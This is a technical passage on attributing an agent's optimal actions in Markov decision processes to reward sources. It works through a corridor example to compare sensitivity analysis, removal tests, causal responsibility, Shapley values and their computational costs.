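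Their example is a shop that decides how many items to order in each period. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. An item sells for 150 dollars and costs 20 to produce and 5 per period to store, and the shop can hold three items. The discount factor is 0.9. The uncertain parameters are the fixed cost of placing an order, estimated at 40 dollars, and the penalty for owing a customer an item, estimated at 100. With these estimates, the shop should order enough to reach three items whenever it has fewer than two.

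This policy stays optimal if the ordering cost is anywhere from 46 per cent below its estimate to 4 per cent above it. It also stays optimal if the penalty is any amount above its estimate or up to 3 per cent below it. The 4 and 3 per cent limits both come from the decision whether to order with one item left, where ordering is worth 85 cents more than not ordering, out of a total value of 858.50 dollars.

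The penalty behaves like source A in the corridor. Under the optimal policy, a shop that starts without a backlog never runs one up, so it never pays the penalty and the derivative of its value with respect to the penalty is zero. A 3 per cent fall in the penalty would still change the policy, because running out of stock would then be worth the risk. The derivative with respect to the ordering cost gives the discounted number of orders. From a stock of one, the value falls by 196 dollars for each 100 per cent added to the cost, which corresponds to 4.9 discounted orders at 40 dollars each.

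The ranges for single parameters do not cover errors in several estimates at once. For that case, Tan and Hartman compute a tolerance, the largest percentage by which all the parameters can be wrong together, in any combination of directions, without changing the policy. They divide each condition's margin by the sum of the absolute values of the rates in g and take the smallest result. The shop's tolerance is 2 per cent. The corridor's is set by cell 3 and is 0.5457/(38.37 + 37.29 + 1.62), or 0.7 per cent. An error of that size is enough to change the policy if the model's value for A is too low and its values for B and C are too high.

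If the errors can also vary from period to period, the shop's tolerance drops to 1 per cent. Skipping an order saves 40 dollars now but leads to about 20 dollars' worth of extra orders later. The effects of a constant error on these two amounts partly cancel, but the effects add up if the cost can be high today and low afterwards. Tan and Hartman prove that letting errors vary never increases the tolerance and makes no difference if each parameter affects only one state. Each of the corridor's sources gives its reward in a single cell, so the corridor's tolerance remains 0.7 per cent.

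### How far the value can move

If no reward changes by more than ε, then no optimal Q-value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). This bound can be used without computing visit counts. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the standard proof. Let G be the largest change in any optimal Q-value. Part of that change comes from the immediate reward, which changes by at most ε. The rest comes from the best Q-value in the next state, which changes by at most G and is multiplied by γ. So G ≤ ε + γG, and rearranging gives the bound.

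If every reward changes by up to ε, the value of a state can change by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. An action stays optimal if its margin exceeds twice this bound, since its value could fall by the full bound while the alternative's rises by the same amount. For cell 3, this guarantees that the agent still goes right if no reward changes by more than 0.027. The guarantee is cautious because it allows for changes in all nine cells and assumes that the two routes have no visits in common. If only the three sources can change, a calculation from the visit counts guarantees the same choice for any change up to 0.070.

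Convexity bounds the gain in value more closely when the policies before and after a change are known. The gain is at least the change in reward times the old policy's visit count, and at most the change in reward times the new policy's visit count. When A rises from 10 to 12, these bounds are 0 and 7.67, and the actual gain is 7.13.

No comparable bound exists for the optimal policy. At A = 10.13 the agent in cell 3 always goes right, and at 10.15 it always goes left, although the cell's value barely changes. Xu studies these jumps because language models also learn from rewards, and argues that near-ties between answers could explain some abrupt changes in their behaviour. The mathematics applies only to policies that are exactly optimal, so how far it explains a trained model's behaviour is an empirical question.

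### Policies that choose better actions more often

One way to remove the jumps is to let the agent choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the lack of smoothness as a reason for studying such "soft" policies. The usual method adds a bonus to the reward at every step, equal to a temperature T times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. With rewards that depend only on the state, the optimal soft policy satisfies

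Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = T log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T), summing over actions

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T).

As T approaches zero, the second equation becomes the ordinary maximum, which gives the Bellman optimality equation (*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

To see how the policy responds to a reward, raise the reward in one state, c, by a small amount and differentiate each equation.

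1. The derivative of V(s) is the average of the derivatives of Q(s, a), weighted by the probability of each action.
2. The derivative of Q(s, a) is 1 if s is c (otherwise 0), plus γ times the expected derivative of V in the next state.
3. Discounted visit counts satisfy the same pair of equations. The derivative of V(s) is therefore N_c(s), the discounted number of visits to c from s, and the derivative of Q(s, a) is N_c(s, a), the number after first taking action a.
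4. The logarithm of π(a | s) is (Q(s, a) − V(s))/T, so

∂ log π(a | s)/∂r(c) = ( N_c(s, a) − N_c(s) )/T.

When the reward at a source rises, an action becomes more likely if it leads to more visits to that source than the agent would otherwise expect from the same state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) derive this result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for processes with a fixed number of steps. They also give the second derivative of the value, which exists everywhere when the temperature is above zero, so the value has no kinks. Neu and Szepesvári had earlier found a formula of the same form for an agent that chooses actions by a softmax over the ordinary optimal Q-values. The visit counts in their formula assume optimal behaviour after the first step.

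At a temperature of 1, the agent in the corridor goes right from cell 3 with probability 0.63. In every other cell with a choice it makes the better move more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the visit counts for the two routes are almost the same as before. The derivatives of the log-probability of going right are:

| Source | Count after going right | Average count from cell 3 | Derivative at T = 1 |
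|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| B | 3.11 | 1.97 | +1.14 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.51 | +0.30 |

A now has the largest effect of the three. The average count from cell 3 includes the 37 per cent of cases in which the agent goes left, so A, at the end of the rejected route, enters the calculation, with a negative sign. Raising A by 0.1 would cut the probability of going right from 63 to 54 per cent, and at A's switching threshold of 10.14 the two moves are equally likely.

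With only two actions, the derivative simplifies to the difference between their visit counts, multiplied by the probability of the other action and divided by T. Multiplying by the size of each reward gives −14.1 for A, +13.7 for B and +0.6 for C. These are Juozapaitis and colleagues' reward differences for cell 3, each multiplied by 0.37. So with two actions, ranking rewards by how much they make an action more likely gives the same order as ranking them by how much they make it better.

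At temperature T = 0.1, the agent goes right 99.6 per cent of the time, and A's derivative shrinks to −0.16 because a probability so close to 1 has little room to change. As T falls further, A disappears from the explanation again. Differentiating the log-odds instead avoids this. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of going right and left, which equals the margin between the two actions divided by T. Their derivative for A is therefore −3.84/T, however rare the left move becomes. If the temperature is too high, the agent often moves at random in every cell. This changes its visit counts, so the derivatives explain a policy other than the optimal one.

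The temperature T also determines how suddenly the policy changes direction. At T = 1, A's reward must increase by about 1.15 to raise the probability of going left from 10 to 90 per cent. At T = 0.1, an increase of 0.11 is enough. Xu proves that a soft policy changes in proportion to the change in the reward, though it sometimes chooses worse actions.

### Changes in the transition probabilities

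The optimal policy depends on where actions lead as well as on what the states pay. Suppose that an agent moving right from cell 5 slips back to cell 4 with probability ε. To first order, the change in the start state's value is

ε × γ × N(5) × ( V(4) − V(6) ) = ε × 0.9 × 0.81 × (43.24 − 51.16) = −5.77ε.

The visit count measures how often the agent risks slipping, and the difference in values measures how much value each slip loses. A slip probability of 1 per cent lowers the value from cell 3 by about 0.06. At 8.8 per cent, the agent should go left to A instead, even though no reward has changed. The first-order estimate of this threshold, 9.5 per cent, is too high because an agent that has slipped back may slip again on its next attempt, so the visit counts change along with the probability. Value is therefore not linear in the transition probabilities, and the simple ranges that work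 for rewards do not apply to them.

Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, develop this kind of derivative for general processes with a fixed number of steps. Transport planning motivated the work, because modellers in that field often leave out unlikely events for lack of data. The derivative estimates how much the optimal value would change if the model included such an event with a small probability, which helps modellers judge whether the data is worth collecting.

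In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) study models whose transition probabilities are uncertain but lie within sets the modeller specifies. They compute the derivatives of measures such as expected reward with respect to those probabilities. A Markov chain has no actions to choose, so one would have to fix the policy before applying the method to a decision process. The derivatives would then show which probabilities most affect the policy's value.

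## Removing a source, assigning responsibility and sharing credit

Sensitivity analysis changes a reward gradually. A removal test is a cruder experiment in which one sets a reward source to zero, solves the process again and checks whether the optimal action in a given state changes.

In cell 3 of the corridor, the agent goes right. Removing either B or C makes it go left, but removing A doesn't change its move, so by this test B and C matter to the decision and A doesn't. In cells 4 to 7, only removing B reverses the move, and in cells 1 and 2, only removing A does.

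The test can also measure how much value the agent loses. Removing B lowers the value of cell 3 by just 0.55, although the agent receives 37.29 from B, because A is almost as good a destination. Removing C also lowers it by 0.55, and removing A doesn't change it. The three losses add up to 1.09, which leaves most of the 38.91 unassigned. The loss from removing a source can't exceed the value the agent receives from it, since the agent could always keep to its old route and lose only that value.

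### Two sources that each suffice

Suppose a fourth source, D, gives a reward of 2 in cell 6. An agent going right from cell 3 now collects C and D on its way to B, and going right has a value of 40.37. Removing only C lowers this to 38.75, and removing only D lowers it to 38.91. Both values are higher than the 38.37 from going left, so the agent still goes right in either case.

By the removal test, neither C nor D matters. But if both are removed, the value of the right route falls to 37.29 and the agent goes left. The agent needs at least one of the two small rewards to prefer the right route, and the test misses this because either one is enough. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

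Removing sources in groups helps only partly. Removing C and D together reverses the move, but so does removing B with C, with D, or even with a source that has no effect. A group test therefore needs a rule for which members belong in the explanation.

### Causes and responsibility

Theories of causation offer such a rule. They often use a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each one depends on the others. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) builds one for the computation that produces a policy. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) extends the method and tests it further.

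The variables in their model include every reward, every transition probability and the value of every state. For each state and action there is also a true-or-false variable for whether the policy chooses that action. The equations are those of value iteration, plus a rule that selects the best action. The discount factor stays fixed as background, and the modeller can fix other variables too, such as the transition probabilities when only the rewards are of interest. (The published rule for selecting an action compares only the values of the next states. This is enough in the corridor, but a reward that depends on the action has to enter the comparison as well.)

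The event to explain is an action, such as going right from cell 3. A set of variables X, with its current values, is a weak cause of the event if two conditions hold:

1. X has these values and the event occurs.
2. There are new values for X, and for some set W of other variables, such that
   - (a) the event does not occur when X and W both take their new values, and
   - (b) the event still occurs when X keeps its current values, whichever members of W take their new ones.

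W is the witness set, and it may be empty. In the full definition, condition (b) must also hold when intermediate quantities, such as state values, stay at their original levels.

C is a weak cause, with D as the witness set W and zero as the new value for both C and D. When both are zero, the agent goes left. When C is restored, the agent goes right, whether or not D is restored too. The same argument with C and D swapped shows that D is a weak cause. B is a weak cause with an empty witness set, because removing B alone reverses the move.

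Condition (b) requires that removing the witness set alone not change the agent's behavior. Without this condition, an irrelevant source could count as a cause because the agent goes left when that source and B are both removed.

C and D together also form a weak cause, with an empty witness set. An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause, so C and D are each actual causes, but the pair is not.

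Responsibility measures how directly a cause makes a difference. The definition comes from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern:

responsibility = 1/(1 + |W|), using the smallest witness set that works.

B has a responsibility of 1, and C and D each have 1/2, because one other source has to change before either makes a difference. If any one of k sources were enough, each would have a responsibility of 1/k. In the original corridor, without D, B and C each have a responsibility of 1. The scores add up to 2 in both versions of the corridor, so they are not shares of a whole.

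### Which alternative values to allow

If rewards can only be removed, A has no responsibility in either version, since removing A makes going right more attractive. But the definition allows any alternative value in a variable's range. If that range included 11 for A's reward, setting it to 11 would make going left worth 42.21, and the agent would go left. A would then have a responsibility of 1, although the agent never visits it under the original rewards.

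A wider range of reward values can also add weaker causes. In cell 4 of the original corridor, removing C never reverses the move in a way that satisfies condition (b). But if B's reward could be 9.8, the agent would go right with C and left without it, so C would have a responsibility of one half.

Nashed and Goldman give an example in which the range matters. A robot chooses between left and right on a grid with four goals, whose rewards are 80, −50, −40 and 100. Each reward can take values from −100 to 100. The robot goes left. The analysis finds two causes, the reward of 80 at goal 1, which scores 0.30, and the reward of −40 at goal 3, which scores 0.55. Goal 3 is on the right-hand route, so the higher score belongs to a reward that the robot avoids. The reward of 100 at goal 4, also on the right, is not a cause because it's already at the top of its range and can't become more attractive.

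In a second version, the robot gains 2 points for each repair instead of losing 1. Goal 3 is then the only cause, because the robot goes left to be repaired over and over and never reaches goal 1. The researchers point out that this result could alert a designer to a badly specified reward.

Which range to use depends on the question. Someone asking which existing rewards the action depends on can compare each reward with zero. A designer asking which rewards could change the action needs the range of values they might choose.

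### The Mean RESP algorithm

The scores of 0.30 and 0.55 in the robot example are not of the form 1/(1 + |W|). They come from an algorithm called Mean RESP, which also takes into account how many of the possible changes would affect the action. In the 2022 version, it does the following for each candidate set X:

1. Start with an empty witness set W.
2. Go through every set W of the current size and every assignment of values to it. Check condition (b) by keeping X at its current values and changing each part of W in turn. If the action changes, reject the assignment, but still include it in the count of assignments tried.
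3. For each assignment that passes, give X every alternative value and count how often the action changes. Divide this count by the number of values X can take.
4. Add up the results for all assignments of this size. Divide the sum by the number of assignments tried, and then by 1 + |W|.
5. If the score is above zero, record X as a weak cause and stop. Otherwise, add one variable to the size of W and go back to step 2.

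In the corridor with D, suppose each source has two possible values, its current reward and zero. Setting B to zero changes the action even with an empty witness set. Since this is one of B's two possible values, B's score is 1/2.

C needs a witness set of one source. Three candidates with two values each give six assignments. Only setting D to zero reveals C's effect, and that assignment contributes 1/2, so C's score is (1/2)/(6 × 2) = 1/24. D's score is the same. B's score is 12 times C's, while its plain responsibility is only twice C's.

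The average also depends on which other sources are listed. Adding a fifth source that never affects the action would raise the number of assignments to eight and lower C's score to 1/32, although C's plain responsibility would still be one half. Mean RESP scores are therefore hard to compare between models with different lists of variables.

Nashed and colleagues generalise the algorithm so that it can use an older definition of weak cause with a simpler condition (b), average over witness sets of every size instead of stopping at the smallest, or skip the division by the number of values. They find no basic principle that favours one of these choices, which can change the scores and which variables count as causes.

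### When the causal analysis is exact

The causal model needs a graph in which influence flows only from later states to earlier ones. A process with a fixed number of steps can be represented this way by giving each state a separate copy for each step. Nashed and colleagues prove that the graph then preserves every cause-and-effect relationship in the choice of action. Rewards and probabilities must have a finite list of possible values, so the analysis is exact only to the spacing between those values. The analysis is exact for any process with discrete states if it only examines how features of the current state affect a fixed policy.

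The corridor task never ends, and its value equations are circular because the values of cells 7 and 8 depend on each other. For such problems, the method sets a horizon and keeps only the influence of states further from the start on states nearer to it. In the corridor, this would remove the link from cell 7 to cell 8, and with it the effect of the agent's repeated visits to B.

Limiting the corridor to a fixed number of steps would make the analysis exact, but it would also change the problem. With 20 steps the optimal first move is left, so there would be no move right to explain. When only the rewards vary, it's simpler to solve the original process again for each combination of values, which is how the responsibilities above were found.

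### Errors from sampling

Most real problems have too many combinations to search exhaustively, so Nashed and colleagues also give a version of Mean RESP that samples them at random. This version can miss a real cause but never reports a false one, because a score rises above zero only if a sampled combination satisfies the definition. If a set's true score is ρ, the probability of missing it after n independent samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For a score of 0.05, 100 samples reduce this bound to about 0.6 per cent.

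The score also becomes more accurate with more samples, though more slowly when there are many other variables. In tests on 60 states of Lunar Lander, the sampled scores soon came close to the exact ones, but the ranking of the causes took longer to settle. This suggests that many scores were nearly equal, so small errors could change their order.

### Which explanations people preferred

In the first of two user studies, 189 people from the United States and Canada watched three short clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations of what the car had done by how well each would help someone understand it. Four came from the causal method and cited rewards, transition probabilities, future states or features of the current state. The other three came from earlier methods without a formal theory of causation, including Khan and colleagues' method for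 rewards.

For each kind of information that both approaches covered, participants preferred the causal explanation (p < 0.0001). They liked explanations based on current or future states best. Causal explanations based on rewards ranked below the older method based on state features but above Khan and colleagues' method.

The causal explanations may have done well because they were more complete. In one clip, the only reason the older method gave for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. All the explanations used the word "because", including those from methods that aren't meant to find causes. The study measured preference, so it can't show whether participants understood the policy better.

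The second study had 199 participants. Half imagined themselves as passengers with no control over the car, and the others as drivers who could take over at any time. Each participant saw eight clips, each with one causal explanation, and rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation increased their trust and understanding and whether it was necessary. The groups differed clearly only on explanations that cited future states (p = 0.005). The evidence of a difference on explanations that cited rewards was weaker (p = 0.06) and did not meet the study's threshold of 0.0125.

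The most common answer was "somewhat agree", and ratings of trust, understanding and necessity tended to rise together, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.69. When asked whether they would take control after each explanation, the drivers seemed most inclined to do so after explanations based on rewards and least inclined after those based on the current state. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that the simulation was not very realistic.

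### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, divides a total among the sources, whereas responsibility does not. If the sources are added to an empty process one at a time, each source's contribution is the change it makes when it is added. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

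Let v(S) be the quantity to explain when only the sources in S are present, and let n be the number of sources. The Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) ),

summing over all sets S that do not contain i. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out the four conditions that make this rule unique. The credits must add up to the difference between the quantity with all contributors present and the quantity with none. Two contributors that always make the same difference must receive the same credit, and one that never makes any difference must receive none. If the quantity is a weighted sum of two others, its credits must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

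For the corridor, the calculation needs the solution for all eight combinations of A, B and C:

| Sources present | Value of cell 3 | Optimal move |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | tie |
| A | 38.37 | left |
| B | 37.29 | right |
| C | 8.53 | right |
| A and B | 38.37 | left |
| A and C | 38.37 | left |
| B and C | 38.91 | right |
| A, B and C | 38.91 | right |

The value of cell 3 can be shared among sources A, B and C by averaging what each adds over the six orders in which they can be introduced. A adds 38.37 in the two orders where it comes first, 1.07 when it follows only B, 29.84 when it follows only C, and nothing in the two orders where it comes last. Its average is 17.94. The same calculation gives 17.68 for B and 3.29 for C, and the three credits add up to 38.91.

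A therefore gets the most credit, even though the agent never visits it. This happens because the Shapley calculation averages over processes in which B or C is missing, where A is often the best destination. The result measures how useful each source is to an agent that can change its plans, rather than where the agent's reward comes from. If the policy stays fixed, each source adds the value the agent receives from it, regardless of the order in which the sources are added, so the Shapley values are 0 for A, 37.29 for B and 1.62 for C.

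We can instead share credit for the choice of "right". Let v be 1 when the optimal move is right, and 0 when it is left or when there are no rewards. Adding B raises v from 0 to 1 when B comes first or last, which happens in four of the six orders, so B's credit is 2/3. C's credit is also 2/3, by the same count. Adding A lowers v from 1 to 0 when A comes second, which happens in two of the six orders, so A's credit is −1/3. The three credits sum to 1.

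B and C get equal credit although B gives six times as much reward per visit. Beechey and colleagues describe a similar case, a parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party gets a third of the credit for passing a vote.

These figures depend on how one counts the tie between the two moves in the empty process. Counting it as one half gives −1/2 for A and 1/2 each for B and C, which total only 1/2. A modeller therefore has to say what the agent would do without rewards before sharing credit for its action.

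The Shapley value also assigns credit when two sources, C and D, would each suffice. Adding D leaves B's credit for the choice of right at 2/3 and A's at −1/3, and splits C's original 2/3 equally between C and D.

### What the credit is for

The same three sources can get quite different credits depending on which quantity is shared. The third row below uses the margin of right over left, assuming the agent acts optimally after its first step in each of the eight processes.

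| Quantity shared | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of cell 3, policy fixed | 0 | 37.29 | 1.62 | 38.91 |
| Value of cell 3, policy solved again | 17.94 | 17.68 | 3.29 | 38.91 |
| Margin of right over left, solved again | −7.56 | 6.97 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| Choice of right | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

A has the highest credit for the value and a negative credit for the choice. These are consistent because A makes the agent better off in some of the eight processes but never makes it more inclined to go right. Saying that "A has the highest Shapley value" would therefore mislead anyone who asked why the agent goes right. One has to choose which quantity to credit, and whether the policy may change, before calculating credits.

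Nashed and colleagues show that the expected score of the sampled version of Mean RESP is a kind of Shapley value that gives less weight to changes needing a larger witness set. They also state that a single variable's Shapley value is never lower than its responsibility score. Source A is a counterexample when rewards can only be removed, because its Shapley value for the choice of right is −1/3 and its responsibility score is zero. A's Shapley value is negative because of combinations in which the agent already goes left. The score ignores these combinations, and the proof overlooks the possibility that they can make the Shapley value negative.

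One experiment compared two versions of Mean RESP with a standard Shapley method on 60 states from each of four problems: Lunar Lander, a taxi simulation, blackjack and motorway driving. The methods ranked features of the state, not rewards. Their sets of top-ranked features differed by about 10 to 20 per cent on average. In some cases the two versions of Mean RESP agreed less with each other than with the Shapley method. There was no correct ranking to check against, so the experiment can't show which method was better.

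### Credit to features, states and actions

That comparison divided credit among state features because most work on Shapley values in reinforcement learning does so. Beechey and colleagues set up the problem for three quantities: the agent's behaviour, the outcome (its expected reward) and a prediction of that outcome. To "remove" a feature, they hide it from the agent and leave the rewards unchanged. The agent then follows its policy averaged over all the states that match the features it can still see, weighted by how often it visits each state.

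In one example, a car reads the direction and distance to its destination from road signs. At the first junction the sign points right, and the car turns right, but the left-hand route is equally long. If the car follows the arrow when the sign is visible and otherwise turns at random, the direction gets a credit of 0.5 for the right turn. The direction gets no credit for the outcome, because the car can expect a total reward of 8 whichever way it turns. At the next junction a wrong turn would end the journey, and the direction gets a credit of 5 for the outcome.

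An explanation of this kind doesn't identify reward sources. The corridor's state has only one feature, the cell number, so that feature would get all the credit for every move, regardless of the rewards from A, B and C.

Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, score states and paths by their importance for reaching a target. For a given policy, a state's importance is the probability of visiting that state and then reaching the target, divided by the probability of reaching the target at all. If no policy is given, they report the lowest and highest importance that any policy with a chance of success can produce. In their model of a loan application, every successful applicant passes through a final review, so that state's importance is 1 under every such policy. The state where the applicant gives up in anger has an importance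 of 0.

In the corridor, the measure would give cell 5 an importance of 1 for reaching cell 8 from cell 3. Cells 4, 6 and 7 would also get 1, since the agent has to cross all of them. These scores would be the same if C gave no reward, even though the agent would then go left.

Credit can also go to individual actions. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) start from one recorded run and replace some of its actions with choices from a baseline policy. They keep the recorded chance events wherever the state and action still match the record, and draw new ones elsewhere. They then divide the difference between the recorded reward and the reward in the altered run among the actions.

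They illustrate this with a process that has two branches. On one, the agent's last action determines whether it gets a reward of 1. On the other, a coin toss does. When the agent wins on the second branch, their method gives the last action no credit, whereas several established methods do give it credit. Li and colleagues use these credits as replacement rewards to speed up learning, and prove that doing so does not change the optimal policy. The credits show which decisions earned the reward in a particular run, but not which reward source made those decisions optimal.

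## What an exact attribution costs and when it is cheap

Sharing credit among the corridor's three sources required solving the process eight times, once for each combination of rewards. With 20 sources, there would be 1,048,576 combinations. Received values need only one solution, however many sources there are, because they describe a single policy. Methods that let the agent plan again for different rewards need more computation.

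### Counting the solutions

Once a planner has the optimal policy, solving one system of linear equations gives the discounted visit counts from the chosen start. Those counts determine the received value and derivative for every source. To compare two actions or find a switching threshold, the planner also needs the counts after the rejected action, which come from solving the same equations with a different starting point.

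With k reward sources, removal tests require solving the MDP k more times, each time with one source set to zero. Responsibility, Shapley values with replanning, and the smallest set of sources that would produce the same action all depend on combinations of sources. A table of 2ᵏ solutions is enough to compute all three if each source is either present or absent, but the table would need 10ᵏ solutions if each reward could take ten values.

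| What one wants to know | Solutions needed | 3 sources | 10 sources | 20 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received values, derivatives, comparison of two actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removal tests | 1 + k | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| Responsibility, Shapley values with replanning, smallest sufficient set | up to 2ᵏ | 8 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

For a single start state, one can often skip most of the removal tests. If no reward is negative, removing a source lowers the preferred action's value by at most the value received from that source, and it can't raise the value of any other action. Removing a source therefore can't change the move if its received value is smaller than the preferred action's margin over the next best. In cell 4, the margin for moving right is 8.22, and the agent receives nothing from A and 1.80 from C, so only B needs a test. In cell 3, where the margin is 0.55, both B and C need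 tests.

### What one solution costs

When a process comes with a full list of its states and transition probabilities, a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is also P-complete. This places it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so using many processors at once is unlikely to make it very fast. They showed that deterministic problems such as the corridor are an exception. The difficulty of using many processors also applies only to computing a single solution. The 2ᵏ solutions for a set of Shapley values don't depend on one another, so they can be divided among separate computers.

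*Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) compares the current bounds. Let S be the number of states and A the total number of state-action pairs. Evaluating a policy takes at most about S^2.37 operations. Value iteration takes about S × A/(1 − γ) operations, times a logarithmic factor that depends on the required accuracy.

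Value iteration gives only approximate values, however, and there is no known way to calculate from the size of the problem how accurate they must be to guarantee the right action in every state. Graur and colleagues instead eliminate actions. In each round, they use an approximate solution and some policy evaluations to prove that at least one remaining action belongs to no optimal policy. The number of rounds can grow in proportion to A, but testing a randomly chosen policy in each round reduces the expected number to roughly S. One of the resulting bounds is about S²A + S^3.5, again with logarithmic factors.

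Exactness matters more for attribution than for control. An agent that went left from cell 3 would lose only 1.4 per cent of the optimal value. But it would receive 38.37 from A and nothing from B or C, so an explanation based on this nearly optimal policy would include none of the sources the optimal policy uses.

Deterministic problems take less computation to solve. *Improved Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs, 2VPI Feasibility, and Discounted All-Pairs Shortest Paths* (Karczmarz, 2021) reports that Madani, Thorup and Zwick found an exact algorithm whose running time grows with n × m, where n is the number of states and m the number of possible moves. The algorithm requires the same discount factor for every move, but the size of that factor doesn't affect the bound. n × m is 144 for the corridor (9 × 16) and about four trillion for an open grid with a million cells.

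According to Karczmarz, a better general bound would be a breakthrough, because n × m is also the best bound of this kind for the simpler problem of detecting a cycle of negative total length in a graph. The peak algorithms can beat this bound on open grids only because they assume that there are few rewards and that a formula gives the distances.

All these bounds depend on the number of states, which can be enormous even when the process has a short description. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence describes this process, but writing it out in full takes 1,024 states and more than ten million transition probabilities. When the input is a compact description, deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected reward is PSPACE-hard, which almost certainly rules out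 a polynomial-time method.

The optimal policy may not have a compact form either. Liberatore proved that some compactly described processes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting have no optimal policy of polynomial size, even as a logic circuit. The proof relies on an assumption that most complexity theorists believe, that the polynomial hierarchy (a series of increasingly hard classes of problems) doesn't collapse to one of its lower levels.

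A long horizon can have a similar effect. Pérez, Shirmohammadi and their co-authors proved that computing an optimal policy for n steps is EXPTIME-complete when n is written in binary. In the worst case, the computation time is exponential in the length of the input, and a horizon of a million steps adds only 20 binary digits to that length.

### Finding the smallest explanation

An exhaustive search needs 2ᵏ solutions, but a cleverer method might need fewer. The closest hardness results concern sets of states rather than sets of reward sources.

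Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, look for the smallest part of a process that still reaches a goal with at least a given probability, when leaving that part counts as failure. Such a part shows which states are responsible for the result. They prove that deciding whether such a part of a given size exists is NP-complete, even when there are no actions to choose and the process never returns to a state, so probably no method is fast in every case. Jantsch, Piribauer and Baier (2021), in *Witnessing subsystems for probabilistic systems with low tree width*, note that the search takes polynomial time when the states form a tree, but prove that it remains NP-hard for graphs that merely resemble a path.

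The problem is much easier for reward sources under a fixed policy than for states on the way to a goal, because received values add up, while a state on the path is useless without the rest of the path. The fewest sources that supply 90 per cent of a state's value can be found by adding sources from the largest received value down until they reach that share. In cell 3, source B alone is enough. This method stops working when the agent can replan, because the effect of one source then depends on which others are present.

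Exact causal analysis needs more computation in the worst case, since its variables can include every reward and transition probability. Nashed and colleagues' bound for exact Mean RESP grows exponentially with the number of variables, while their bound for the sampled version is exponential only in the maximum witness set size. In timing tests on Lunar Lander, the exact version slowed sharply as the number of state features rose, while the sampled version remained fast.

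They also suggest varying the rules behind a model instead of its separate entries. If a single slip probability determines thousands of transitions, it is enough to vary that one number. Likewise, a fuel price that enters the reward in a thousand states can count as one source, which reduces the number of combinations from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to two.

### Estimating received values from simulated runs

Someone who already has a policy and a simulator can estimate received values without a pass over all the states. They start each run in the state of interest and follow the policy. Whenever a source produces a reward at step t, they multiply the reward by γᵗ and add it to that source's total for that run. The average of a source's totals over many runs estimates its received value.

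To find how many runs this takes, divide each source's total by the largest amount that a run could collect from it, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded numbers, the average of n runs is wrong by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the k averages is wrong by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

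n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

For 10 sources, an error of at most 0.05 of the range and 95 per cent confidence, n is ln(400)/0.005, or 1,199 runs. For 100 sources it rises only to 1,659, but halving the permitted error quadruples it. At a discount factor of 0.9, each run can stop after 44 steps, because everything later is worth less than 1 per cent of the most that a source could pay by paying at every step. The whole estimate then takes about 53,000 simulated steps, whether the process has nine states or nine billion. (The corridor needs only one run, since nothing in it is random.)

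An error of 5 per cent of the range can still be too large. Suppose a source gives a reward of 1,000 at the start of one run in a hundred and otherwise nothing. Its received value is 10, but the permitted error is 50. The bound is conservative, since the typical error after 1,199 runs would be about 3, but even that is nearly a third of the value.

Close decisions also need more runs. In a noisy version of the corridor, where moving right was still worth 0.55 more than moving left, a run from cell 3 could collect up to 38.91 in reward. Estimating the value of each move to within half that margin, with 95 per cent confidence in both estimates, could take about 45,000 runs per move.

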